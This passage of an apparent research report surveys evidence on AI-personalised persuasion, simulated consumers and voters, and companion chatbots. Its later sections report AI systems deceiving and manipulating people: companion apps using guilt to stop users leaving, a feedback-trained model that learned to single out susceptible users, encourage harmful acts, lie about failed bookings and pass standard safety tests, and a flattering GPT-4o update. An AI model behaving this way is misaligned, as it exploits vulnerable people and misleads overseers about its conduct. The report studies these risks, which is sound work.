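Most of these comparisons were between messages written for different kinds of people, such as introverts and extraverts. They show that tastes differ, but not whether a tailored ad works better than the ordinary ad that a persuader without personal data would probably send. Only the last study compared those two. Its 297 participants had taken a personality test some months earlier. The software picked each person's most extreme trait out of three, and ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers to suit that trait. Participants rated these ads and generic ones.

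| Advantage of the personalised ad | Weekend in Rome | Sneakers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated effectiveness (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.24 (d = 0.16) | 0.11 (d = 0.08, not significant) |
| Amount people said they would pay | $58 (d = 0.19) | $1.85 (d = 0.10, not significant) |

The $58 is less impressive than it looks, because participants were moving a slider that went up to $2,000 and nobody asked them to pay. All four effects are small by the usual conventions.

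Hackenburg and Margetts made the same comparison for political messages, with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote a message of about 200 words for each participant, arguing for one of four positions. Its prompts included between one and nine facts about some participants, such as their age, religion, occupation and party, no facts about others, and false facts about a third group. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who read no message.

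| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than the generic ones, though the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). They were significantly less persuasive on China and NATO. Each additional fact in a message added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

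The P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the benefit of tailoring. This is consistent with a gain of 0.2 points but not with the gain of about 3 points that some studies have found, at least for short political messages based on demographic details.

The NATO row shows that comparing matched with mismatched messages can be misleading. Tailored messages were almost six times as persuasive as those tailored to false facts, but the generic message was more persuasive than either. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier studies can't separate the benefit of a match from the harm of a mismatch. In practice, a message tailored to an inaccurate twin may well be less persuasive than a generic one.

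Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their result. The best argument for a position may have little to do with who is reading it. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or it may have reduced each group to its most typical member and written something stereotyped and off-putting. Simulations based on demographic details also make the last two errors, so better personal data might fix them, but it wouldn't help if the first explanation is correct.

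Studies using newer models have not settled whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments using GPT-4.5, with 658 and 642 participants. Participants read six short posts asking for donations and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The researchers grouped participants by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Some posts were tailored to the participant's group, some to a different group, and some were generic.

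The paper reports that correct tailoring helped only in the second experiment and that false tailoring hurt in the first. In the second experiment, the human writers addressed readers of their own demographic group, which may have made their tailoring more natural. In both experiments, GPT-4.5's appeals raised slightly more than the human ones. Only ten cents was at stake, so the results may not apply to larger donations.

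### When the model can argue back

A model in conversation can use personal facts where they fit and drop an argument that isn't working. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes on subjects such as school uniforms, with sides assigned at random. Half of the opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

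| Opponent | Odds of higher agreement with the opponent, compared with a human who had no personal data |
|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% |

The last figure, which became famous, compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines two differences. People often take it for the effect of personalisation alone, and *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cites it as confirming how much personalisation adds. Isolating that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data.

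The original paper reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). This means that when the two versions of GPT-4 were not equally persuasive, the one with personal data would have been more persuasive about 60% of the time, though the data are compatible with anything from 49% to 69%. This is still weak evidence that tailoring helps, but the experiment, with 150 debates for each kind of opponent, was too small to support a stronger conclusion.

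In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also tested tailored messages and interactive ones on controversial American issues. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In three studies, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied many factors at once, including whether the model had personal data about the participant, so they could compare the factors' effects. Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100.

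| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing in the model's training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose each reply (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

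The effect of personal data is probably real, since its confidence interval (0.22 to 0.64) excludes zero, but it is the smallest in the table. Each additional factual claim in a conversation came with a gain of 0.30 points, so the effect of personal data was about as large as the gain associated with one or two extra claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues put personal data in the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included it, and gave it to a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. None of these three methods added more than 1 point. Depending on the method, the data included the person's starting opinion, their own explanation of it, and nine further details such as age, ideology, party and trust in AI.

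The reward model comes closest to a test of choosing messages by simulation. At every turn, one model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the reward model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way made open-weight models 2.32 points more persuasive and commercial ones about 0.6 points, so software can pick better messages for real people. Giving the reward model information about the person made little difference to how well it picked.

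However, the models without personal data could still learn a good deal about people over several rounds of political conversation. A model can respond to someone who mentions the rent without knowing their age or party. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing about people in advance, not the value of adapting to them.

A reply can also be tailored to the discussion rather than to the reader. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) argues that this can make counterspeech (replies that push back against hateful or harmful posts) more persuasive. It adds that researchers have done comparatively little work on personalised counterspeech.

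### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers made different comparisons. Tailored messages seem much more persuasive when compared with messages meant for someone else, or with a human opponent, than with a good generic message from the same model. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes another example, in which three political experiments gave people personalised answers and a later analysis found personalisation to be the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a control group that received unpersonalised answers, and the paper appears to count it among those in which personalisation was ineffective.

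It also matters whether a study measured how convincing people found a message, whether they changed their minds, or whether they spent money, because each can happen without the next. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that people rated real Facebook political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their own openness to experience, in samples of 440 and 804. Those ratings don't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

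When Matz and colleagues showed 320 people one ad each, those whose ad matched their personality or politics rated it as more effective, but weren't willing to pay or donate significantly more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which a chatbot asking for charitable donations varied its emotional language and apparent personality. People's trust and empathy changed without corresponding changes in their donations. Studies that rely on ratings will therefore tend to overstate how useful tailoring is to someone who wants votes or sales.

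Some subjects may leave more room for tailoring than others. A weekend in Rome can mean nightlife for one person and museums for another, so an ad can offer each a different trip, whereas sneakers are much the same for everyone. Matz and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results, and add that people may care more about finding a good match when a product is expensive. For a policy such as sanctions on China, the same argument may be the most persuasive for nearly everyone.

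Disagreement over the personal data is harder to resolve. Demographic details are poor guides to what individuals think, and *Personalized to Persuade* argues that personalisation needs richer psychological information, such as personality traits or moral values. The evidence on moral values is mixed. Participants in the studies by Matz and colleagues often preferred climate appeals that matched their values. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told models to appeal to a person's core moral values, the models were significantly less persuasive than when simply told to persuade. The models had to infer those values and may have got them wrong.

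### Richer data and longer contact

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, gave models much more information about each person. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had a summary of the person's answers to a questionnaire about their life, hobbies and psychological traits, which typically took 26 minutes to fill in. Another had summaries of the earlier conversations. A third started each day with no information about the person.

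People rated both personalised versions as much more personal (d = 0.67 and 0.79), but they didn't feel closer to these chatbots. After the first day, they also reported being less inclined to take the chatbots' advice (d = −0.35 and −0.41). The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the version with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The instructions to personalise answers, which both versions had, may have put people off. The gap later narrowed, especially for the version with the questionnaire.

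At the end, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, and participants decided which to accept. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (d = 0.17), but no more of the impossible ones. This difference came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of outcomes tested, so it could easily be due to chance.

The chatbots in this experiment gave advice rather than arguing for a fixed position, so a chatbot trying to persuade people might do better with the same data. Still, the results are some evidence against the idea that richer data automatically give a model more influence.

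*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports contrary evidence from simulations, in which a model changed opinions more when it knew a characteristic such as someone's religious belief than when it knew only their previous answer. The paper therefore hypothesizes that broader profiles will produce larger changes. Simulations are poorly suited to testing this hypothesis because simulated samples exaggerate differences between groups.

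Matz and colleagues had wanted to give ChatGPT each person's whole personality profile, but it wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness instead of a message for someone with all three traits. They went back to using a single trait. The model was from 2023, and newer ones should be better at combining traits.

### Little to gain, or not yet tested?

Tailoring may add very little. The largest experiments used several models, three methods and hundreds of issues, and the gain never exceeded 1 point. Another possibility is that nobody has tested tailoring properly, because the models mostly received a few facts about a person and had to guess what would appeal to someone like that. None of these experiments tried candidate messages on an accurate simulation of the recipient.

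Researchers on the sceptical side accept part of the second argument. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against treating Hackenburg and Margetts's null result from 2024 as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected other experiments to find advantages from personalisation. They had already described their result as a possible lower bound. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation, and noted that most experiments rely on generic, one-off messages.

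The first reading seems right for political messages based on demographic details and stated opinions. The question is open for detailed simulations of individuals, but there are two reasons to expect little gain. First, twins given 500 answers about a person predicted that person's views on new subjects hardly better than demographic details did. Second, a better simulation can raise ρₚ but not σₚ, which depends on how differently people respond. If σₚ is 0.5 points, using even a perfect twin to choose among ten messages gains less than a point.

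The second reason would be much weaker if σₚ were large for some kinds of message. It might be larger for personal decisions than for public policy, because someone deciding whether to leave a job or stop a treatment has reasons that other people don't share. No experiment described here tried to persuade people about such a decision.

A direct test would divide people into three groups. The first would get the message that their own twin responded to best, the second would get the message that someone else's twin responded to best, and the third would get the single message that works best overall. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the twin captures anything personal, and comparing the first and third would show whether tailoring persuades people more than sending everyone the same message.

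The number of people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect researchers want to rule out. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's earlier opinions, about 700 people per group would be enough to detect a gain of 3 points reliably. Detecting a gain of 0.2 points would take more than 150,000 per group. Researchers could therefore find out fairly cheaply whether twins make tailored persuasion dramatically more effective, but showing that they make no difference would be very expensive.

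### Small averages and susceptible people

An average can hide large effects on a few people. Suppose tailoring moves one person in a hundred by an extra 20 points and does nothing for the other ninety-nine. The average gain would be the same as if everyone had moved by an extra 0.2 points. In an experiment the size of Hackenburg and Margetts's, about 86 participants would be in the susceptible group, and only about 14 of them would have seen the generic message. Unless the researchers knew which people to look at, they would miss the effect.

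Tailored messages worked significantly better on people aged 46 or older than on younger people, but their effect did not differ significantly by gender, education, party, religion or political engagement. With six comparisons, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one will look significant by accident, so the age result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings shifts opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. This doesn't necessarily mean that opponents are more gullible, because they have more room to move towards the model's position. The difference comes from the combination of settings as a whole, not from personal data in particular.

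Some people may also be easier to persuade whatever the message says, which the formula represents as bᵢ. Matz and colleagues cite research that links agreeableness to this general susceptibility. A persuader could then do harm without tailoring messages, by using personal data to decide whom to approach. An experiment that assigns people to messages at random doesn't vary who is approached, so it can't measure what a persuader would gain by choosing them.

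How much a small average gain matters depends on what the persuader wants. It limits what a political campaign can achieve, because a campaign has to move a large number of people, but a fraudster may need only one victim. The experiments so far asked paid volunteers about policies, products and small donations. Researchers could not ethically test whether knowing more about lonely or confused people makes it easier to persuade them to hand over their savings.

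## Companies and campaigns that use simulated consumers and voters

Companies and political campaigns already pay for simulated people, mostly to learn how groups of customers or voters will react. One of the best-funded sellers is Simile, a startup in Palo Alto, California. Its founders include Joon Sung Park, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, three of the researchers behind Smallville, according to Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* ("AI begins to predict humans", 2026).

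*Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors put $200 million into Simile in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after the company had raised $100 million. Its clients include the consultancy Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront and the large US pharmacy chain operator CVS Health. Simile says it wants to model all eight billion people on Earth.

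### Why patients don't take their medicine

Dina writes that CVS used 400,000 of Simile's "agentic twins" in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. That is probably the number of people who supplied the data. CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management* describes 2.9 million answers from more than 400,000 participants, and IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026) puts the number of twins at just over 100,000. Participants gave about seven answers each on average, far fewer than the 500 used for each twin in the study by Peng and colleagues, though CVS also draws on customer records.

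CVS knew from earlier research that patients who have better experiences at the pharmacy are more likely to keep taking their medicine, but it didn't know why. Its researchers first checked that the simulated patients, or "twins", reproduced known patterns. Then they made the twins choose between features of the service, so that they couldn't rate everything as important. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly ranked highest, followed by conveniences such as easy refills. Finally, the researchers asked twins who skipped their medicine why they did so. Their reasons included confusing instructions, worry about when to refill and bad experiences with the service.

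Most patients would probably welcome clearer instructions. But a company could follow the same steps to sell people more than they need, by finding out what they worry about and testing which message makes them act. If simulated patients are anxious about refills, a pharmacy can explain exactly when one is due, or it can exaggerate the danger of running out so that patients order early. By the definitions in the first section, the explanation is rational persuasion and the exaggeration is manipulation. Nothing in CVS's account suggests that it sends manipulative messages.

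CVS's medical and commercial aims are hard to separate because it earns money when a patient refills a prescription. It has also used the twins to test which reminders, educational materials and benefits make people intend to refill prescriptions or sign up for clinical services. Before CVS launched prescriptions for pets, its researchers used the twins to study the emotions behind pet ownership, turned the findings into six concepts and tested those within three days. CVS says this would normally take two to three months. It does not report how many more patients took their medicine because of any simulation.

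CVS Health also values being able to ask the twins questions it would hesitate to ask patients, such as whether shame or fear keeps them from taking a medicine. This spares real patients a painful interview, but a manipulator would want the same knowledge. Ricardo Mayerhofer, an engineer at another digital-twin company, told IT Brew that a twin might reveal a real person's daily preferences, plans or weaknesses. The participants consented to the use of their answers, which include political affiliation, but most customers who receive the resulting messages presumably never took part.

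### Accuracy by the sellers' own count

Simile claims 85% to 99% accuracy, and CVS reports 85% to 95%. CVS's venture-capital arm has invested in Simile, so CVS is not a neutral judge.

Such percentages mean little without a baseline. CVS cites about 85% from the study of 1,052 adults, where predicting the most common answer for every participant scored 75%. The 95% is the highest agreement in CVS's internal tests, which checked whether the twins reproduced findings the company already had. CVS also adjusts its twins using past surveys and experiments. If these overlap with the findings in the tests, CVS tested the twins partly on data it had used to adjust them.

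Simile's best-known competitor is Aaru, which Ned Koh and two other teenagers founded in 2024. Aaru simulates populations rather than particular people, using data such as card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records (Roytburg, 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*). Its clients include McDonald's, Bayer and the consultancy EY. In December 2025 it raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion, though some investors invested at a lower valuation. Its annual recurring revenue was then still under $10 million.

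Aaru claims on its website to be more accurate than any survey, mainly because people misreport their own behaviour. Koh's example is an EY survey of 3,600 people, in which 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh puts the real share at 20% to 30%, and Aaru's simulated respondents said about 40%. But this is a single question chosen by the company. Huxiu reports that Aaru's results closely matched the original survey, and presents that as a success too. If both agreeing and disagreeing with a survey count as successes, only a comparison with real behaviour on every question can show how accurate the simulation is.

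Aaru's simulations can be compared with real behaviour in elections, where its record is mixed. Roytburg reports that Aaru came within 2,000 votes of the final count in a New York mayoral race. In September 2024, it projected that Kamala Harris would win the national popular vote by 4.2 points, according to Semafor's *No people, no problem*, but she lost it by about 1.5 points.

Other companies make similar claims. Artificial Societies advertises 2.5 million simulated people and 95% accuracy in its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator (*Artificial Societies*). The polling company YouGov (2026) now promotes its own digital twins. The disappointing results of Peng and colleagues don't directly refute any of these figures, because they tested academic twins rather than commercial ones. But outsiders can't easily confirm the figures. Koh, for example, did not disclose how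 Aaru's models work.

### A test on a bank's customers

One bank has come closer to measuring how much simulated customers help with persuasion. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a comparison, involving about 330,000 customers, between the bank's usual messages and a process that used digital twins to help personalise offers. The new process drew more responses for two kinds of financial offer.

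These were real customers responding to real offers, whereas most experiments on tailoring measured opinions or ratings. However, the comparison doesn't show how much AI contributed. The gain might have come from the twins, the customer data or fresher wording. To find out, the bank could send a third group offers that staff personalised from the same data without the twins.

### Simulated voters in the 2026 midterms

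In April 2026, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reported that Republican campaigns were already using simulated voters ahead of the US midterm elections that November. Their tools included Aaru, which can simulate an area's voters, poll them about a candidate and predict how they will respond to an ad, and MiroFish, which forecasts public opinion with simulated people. Republicans who had used Aaru said that it reproduced the make-up of a local electorate well and was much faster and cheaper than polling. Make-up is easier to get right than reactions, because census data and voter files already describe it. Simulated voters could match the make-up of an electorate perfectly and still react to an ad quite differently from real voters.

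It may take years to learn how much these tools mattered. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* suggests that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. In 2016, the Trump campaign seemed to neglect data and digital advertising. The public learned only afterwards how much the campaign had relied on both, including through Cambridge Analytica, a firm that exploited voters' social media data.

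Some strategists expect the larger changes to come later. *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) describes a Harvard event in September 2026 where the Democratic adviser Doug Sosnik said that 2028 would be the first AI campaign. On this view, polling firms will test messages on simulated groups, especially of voters who avoid politics or don't answer the phone. Sara Fagen, who worked for George W. Bush, expects that 20 million people will eventually receive 20 million different campaigns, but probably not before 2032.

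Others in the business are wary of simulated voters. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Campaigns & Elections, 2026), Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager asking a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The answer may be right, but it didn't come from a voter. Porter worries more about plausible answers than absurd ones, because a campaign would notice the absurd ones. Two voters with nearly the same profile can react very differently to a message, and simulated answers tend to hide such differences.

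Porter also cites a 2024 study in which Bisbee and colleagues compared simulated answers with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Of the relationships they estimated from simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of those that differed pointed in the opposite direction. A campaign using a reversed estimate might aim a message at older voters when it appeals more to younger ones. Newer models may do better, but the results also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or the developer updated the model.

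### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tests a newer model on results it could not have seen in training. For each of 14 competitive races, the researchers drew 1,000 simulated voters from a statistical profile of the state's population, calibrated to the 2024 election results and national figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each simulated voter was to choose each party. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared both the forecasts and polling averages from the day of the freeze with the preliminary results.

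| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, √(Σe²/14), where e is the error in one race. Squaring gives large misses more weight. The polls did better, but 14 races are a small sample, and the number of winners called correctly differed by only one. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so this result is good for its business. It also tested its own simulation rather than one from Simile or Aaru.

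The simulated voters got the direction of most differences between groups right but made the differences too small. In the Pew Research Center's tests, twins made them too large, so a campaign can't apply the same correction to every simulation. The errors were largest for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, which is a problem for strategists who hope to simulate voters who avoid politics.

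Simulated voters that predict elections less accurately than polls might still help choose a persuasive ad. A forecast has to get the level of support right, but an ad test compares two answers from the same simulated voters, so any constant bias cancels out. Suppose an ad raises a candidate's real support from 50% to 51%, and the simulation shows a rise from 55% to 56%. The forecast is 5 points too high, but the estimated effect of the ad, 1 point, is correct.

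Much of the error in the Senate forecasts was of this kind. Without the average lean, the typical error would have been about 6.0 points for the simulated voters (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and about 5.1 for the polls.

A good forecaster can also be useless for choosing ads. Party loyalty and the last election result predict much of a state's vote, but not which of ten ads will work best. The differences between ads are much smaller than the errors in these forecasts. In the 2020 presidential race, those differences had a standard deviation of about a third of a point. Aaru's success in New York is therefore weak evidence that its ad tests work.

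### When a party may rely on simulated voters

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a political party may replace a focus group, a moderated discussion among a few voters, with a simulated one. Under these rules, the decision depends first on what the party wants to learn, and then on how much harm a wrong result could do and how much real data the simulation uses.

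| Purpose | Internal brainstorming | Reversible decisions | Paid ads and targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing messages | Any simulated voters, even a model that has only a short description of a voter | Simulated voters built from real data, with corrections from real people | The same, plus a test on real voters before release |
| Learning how voters form their views | Real focus group | Real focus group | Real focus group |

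Voters in a real group influence one another in ways that current simulations don't reproduce. Models tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and lose minority opinions. Novelli told Karpas that losing these outliers matters because they can change what other people think (*Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, 2026).

Novelli and colleagues also worry about how routine use of simulations would affect a party. A simulation takes hours, while a real focus group takes weeks to organise, so staff under pressure will choose the simulation. After several campaigns, they may no longer be able to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Factions within the party could also rerun a simulation until it supports them. To prevent this, Novelli and colleagues recommend that one team commission the simulation and another interpret it.

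These rules mainly protect parties from bad evidence. They do less to protect voters, because a more accurate simulation could also make a dishonest message more effective. Novelli and colleagues would therefore ban three uses outright, however good the simulation:

- simulating another party's voters to design attacks,
- using simulated people to adjust messages meant to keep particular groups from voting,
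- refining disinformation on simulated focus groups.

None of these aims requires more than ordinary message testing, and the researchers concede that the bans need enforcing. The first ban also seems too broad, since parties already poll their opponents' supporters and an attack can be accurate and relevant. The other two aims are objectionable with or without a simulation.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, warned Karpas that AI-generated opinions could influence what the public thinks, even if no one has bad intentions. This could happen if politicians ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public.

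### Simulating one named person

None of these cases is a documented example of someone simulating a named individual to manipulate them. CVS models particular people but uses the results to design services and messages for groups of customers, and the campaigns simulated electorates. The bank came closest, but its twins may have represented types of customer rather than individuals, and a well-chosen financial offer isn't manipulative in itself.

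Aaru tried to simulate two named people, Donald Trump and Jerome Powell, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, but only to predict what they would do. It failed, even with decades of their public statements to draw on. Koh told Roytburg that there was too much variance, no matter how much data one has on a person. Whether somebody will answer an email should be easier to predict than a president's decisions, but a persuader would usually have much less data about that person.

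Manipulation of this kind could have happened elsewhere unnoticed, because the sender could run the simulation privately on an open-weight model and the target would see only the finished message. Proving that a simulation had shaped the message would probably require access to the sender's files.

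## Agents that talk to the person they are meant to influence

Besides simulating a person in private, an agent can deliver a message to them by talking with them for days or weeks. When an agent built like those in Smallville talks with a real user, most of what it remembers and concludes is about the user.

### When the user becomes the subject

A widow named Ruth, for example, might chat with an agent most evenings. If she mentions on Monday that her daughter hasn't phoned for two weeks, the code stores this in the memory stream. After a few more remarks like it, a reflection combines them into the conclusion that Ruth feels her family has forgotten her. Planning, which kept Klaus from eating lunch three times in Smallville, can spread an aim over many conversations, so the agent doesn't have to bring up everything at once.

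The agent uses these parts to pursue whatever goal its developer gives it. An agent meant to keep Ruth company can ask whether her daughter has called and suggest that Ruth ring her. With the same stored memories and view of Ruth, an agent meant to keep her subscribed can tell her that it always has time for her, even if her daughter doesn't.

The scoring formula from Smallville might favour sensitive disclosures even if nobody intended it to. It gives weight to importance, so Ruth's worst moments would tend to score higher than her small talk. The agent's view of her could also be wrong, in which case acting on it may just annoy her.

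Diamond and Banerjee add that persona, memory and reflection make an agent seem more human than assistants such as Siri, although the agent is not fundamentally more intelligent. They expect people to trust such agents more than they should.

### Attachment and trust

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial" in 1956 to describe television viewers' feeling that they knew a presenter who had never heard of them. A chatbot can answer the user, and one with a memory can bring up what the user said last week, but as far as anyone can tell, the attachment is still one-sided.

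Trust built over time should arguably matter more than any one message. In the formula from the section on tailoring, fitting a message to a person changes only cᵢⱼ, the personal part of that message's effect. Trust in the speaker raises bᵢ, the person's general openness, which makes everything the speaker says afterwards more persuasive. People also tell a trusted agent more about themselves, and the agent can try again later if an argument fails.

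Attachment to an AI grows with time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 talked with it once. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user ("relationship-seeking"), while others were cold and formal.

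On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked with the warmer versions felt 10 points better understood and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also relied on the model about 3 points more, which included acting on its advice. As the novelty wore off, the warmer versions' lead in engagement over the colder ones fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than very warm ones.

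Memory contributed less than one might expect. Giving the model access to earlier chats did not make it more appealing in this experiment. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the chatbot and more inclined to take its advice with each session, whether or not it remembered them. (Everyone in that study used a chatbot, so some of the increase may come from getting used to the study.)

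Memory may do more to encourage people to share personal details. The number of these details in people's messages rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, although the difference in averages, 3.34 details against 3.04, narrowly missed statistical significance. People's own ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ. If the effect is real, people may not notice that they are telling more to a chatbot that remembers them.

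Trust in one AI may also carry over to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions spent a month with a generic chatbot not designed for companionship. Their feelings about their own companion predicted their feelings about the new chatbot, and the two sets of feelings became more alike from the third week on. A persuader might therefore benefit from attachment that someone else's product created.

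None of these studies measured persuasion. Other studies that measured persuasion or trust directly suggest that a friendly manner can backfire. In an experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people read that experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. An AI assistant then made a fixed set of arguments against the experts. The assistant was most persuasive when it was neutral and untailored. Adding warmth (greetings, praise and emojis) or relating the explanations to the person's background made it less persuasive, but doing both made it about as persuasive as the neutral version. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but neither change increased their trust.

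*CompanionSim* (2026) similarly reports that people liked and trusted chatbots less when they claimed to have a relationship with the user. Such claims may come too early, like a stranger saying on the first evening that you are close friends. These experiments did not give the friendship time to develop.

Companion apps already use emotional appeals to keep people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye 1,200 times across six popular apps. The apps answered 37% of these goodbyes with a manipulative appeal, for example to guilt or the fear of missing something. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more likely to want to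 quit the app.

This is good evidence that a well-timed appeal can change what people do, but chatting for a few more minutes is a small concession. The audited conversations were only four exchanges long, so the appeals did not depend on an established relationship.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original persuasive effect remained. An agent that talks to someone every week could presumably renew the effect before it faded. The idea that trust matters more than any message is plausible but untested, because no participant in these studies spent weeks getting to know an agent before it tried to persuade them.

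### Models that learn whom to manipulate

An agent may become manipulative even if its developer only wants satisfied users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model answered, another language model playing the user gave a thumbs up or down, and training made the approved kinds of answer more likely.

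The original model almost always behaved well, but within a few cycles it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling others that failed bookings had gone through. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

In one version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to them and to behave properly with everyone else, because training counts every thumbs up equally. If 98 users in 100 approve of sound advice and two approve only of harmful encouragement, giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs up, while giving each group what it approves of earns 100.

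The model identified susceptible users from their background descriptions, many of which hinted that the person was gullible or dependent. It could still identify them when the researchers removed those hints, provided the groups still differed in some other way. An agent with a long memory would have far more information about the user for making this judgement.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem, presumably because few test questions seem to come from a susceptible user. The remedies were unreliable too. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Having a second model remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began talking users out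 of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, who are often too easy to sway, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in practice. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. When they tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable and did not produce more harm. But the mechanism requires only that some real people approve of answers that are bad for them, which is hard to doubt.

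A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew it within days. It said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It also said that memory of past chats sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. The update flattered users in general, and OpenAI did not report that it singled out susceptible ones.

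### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

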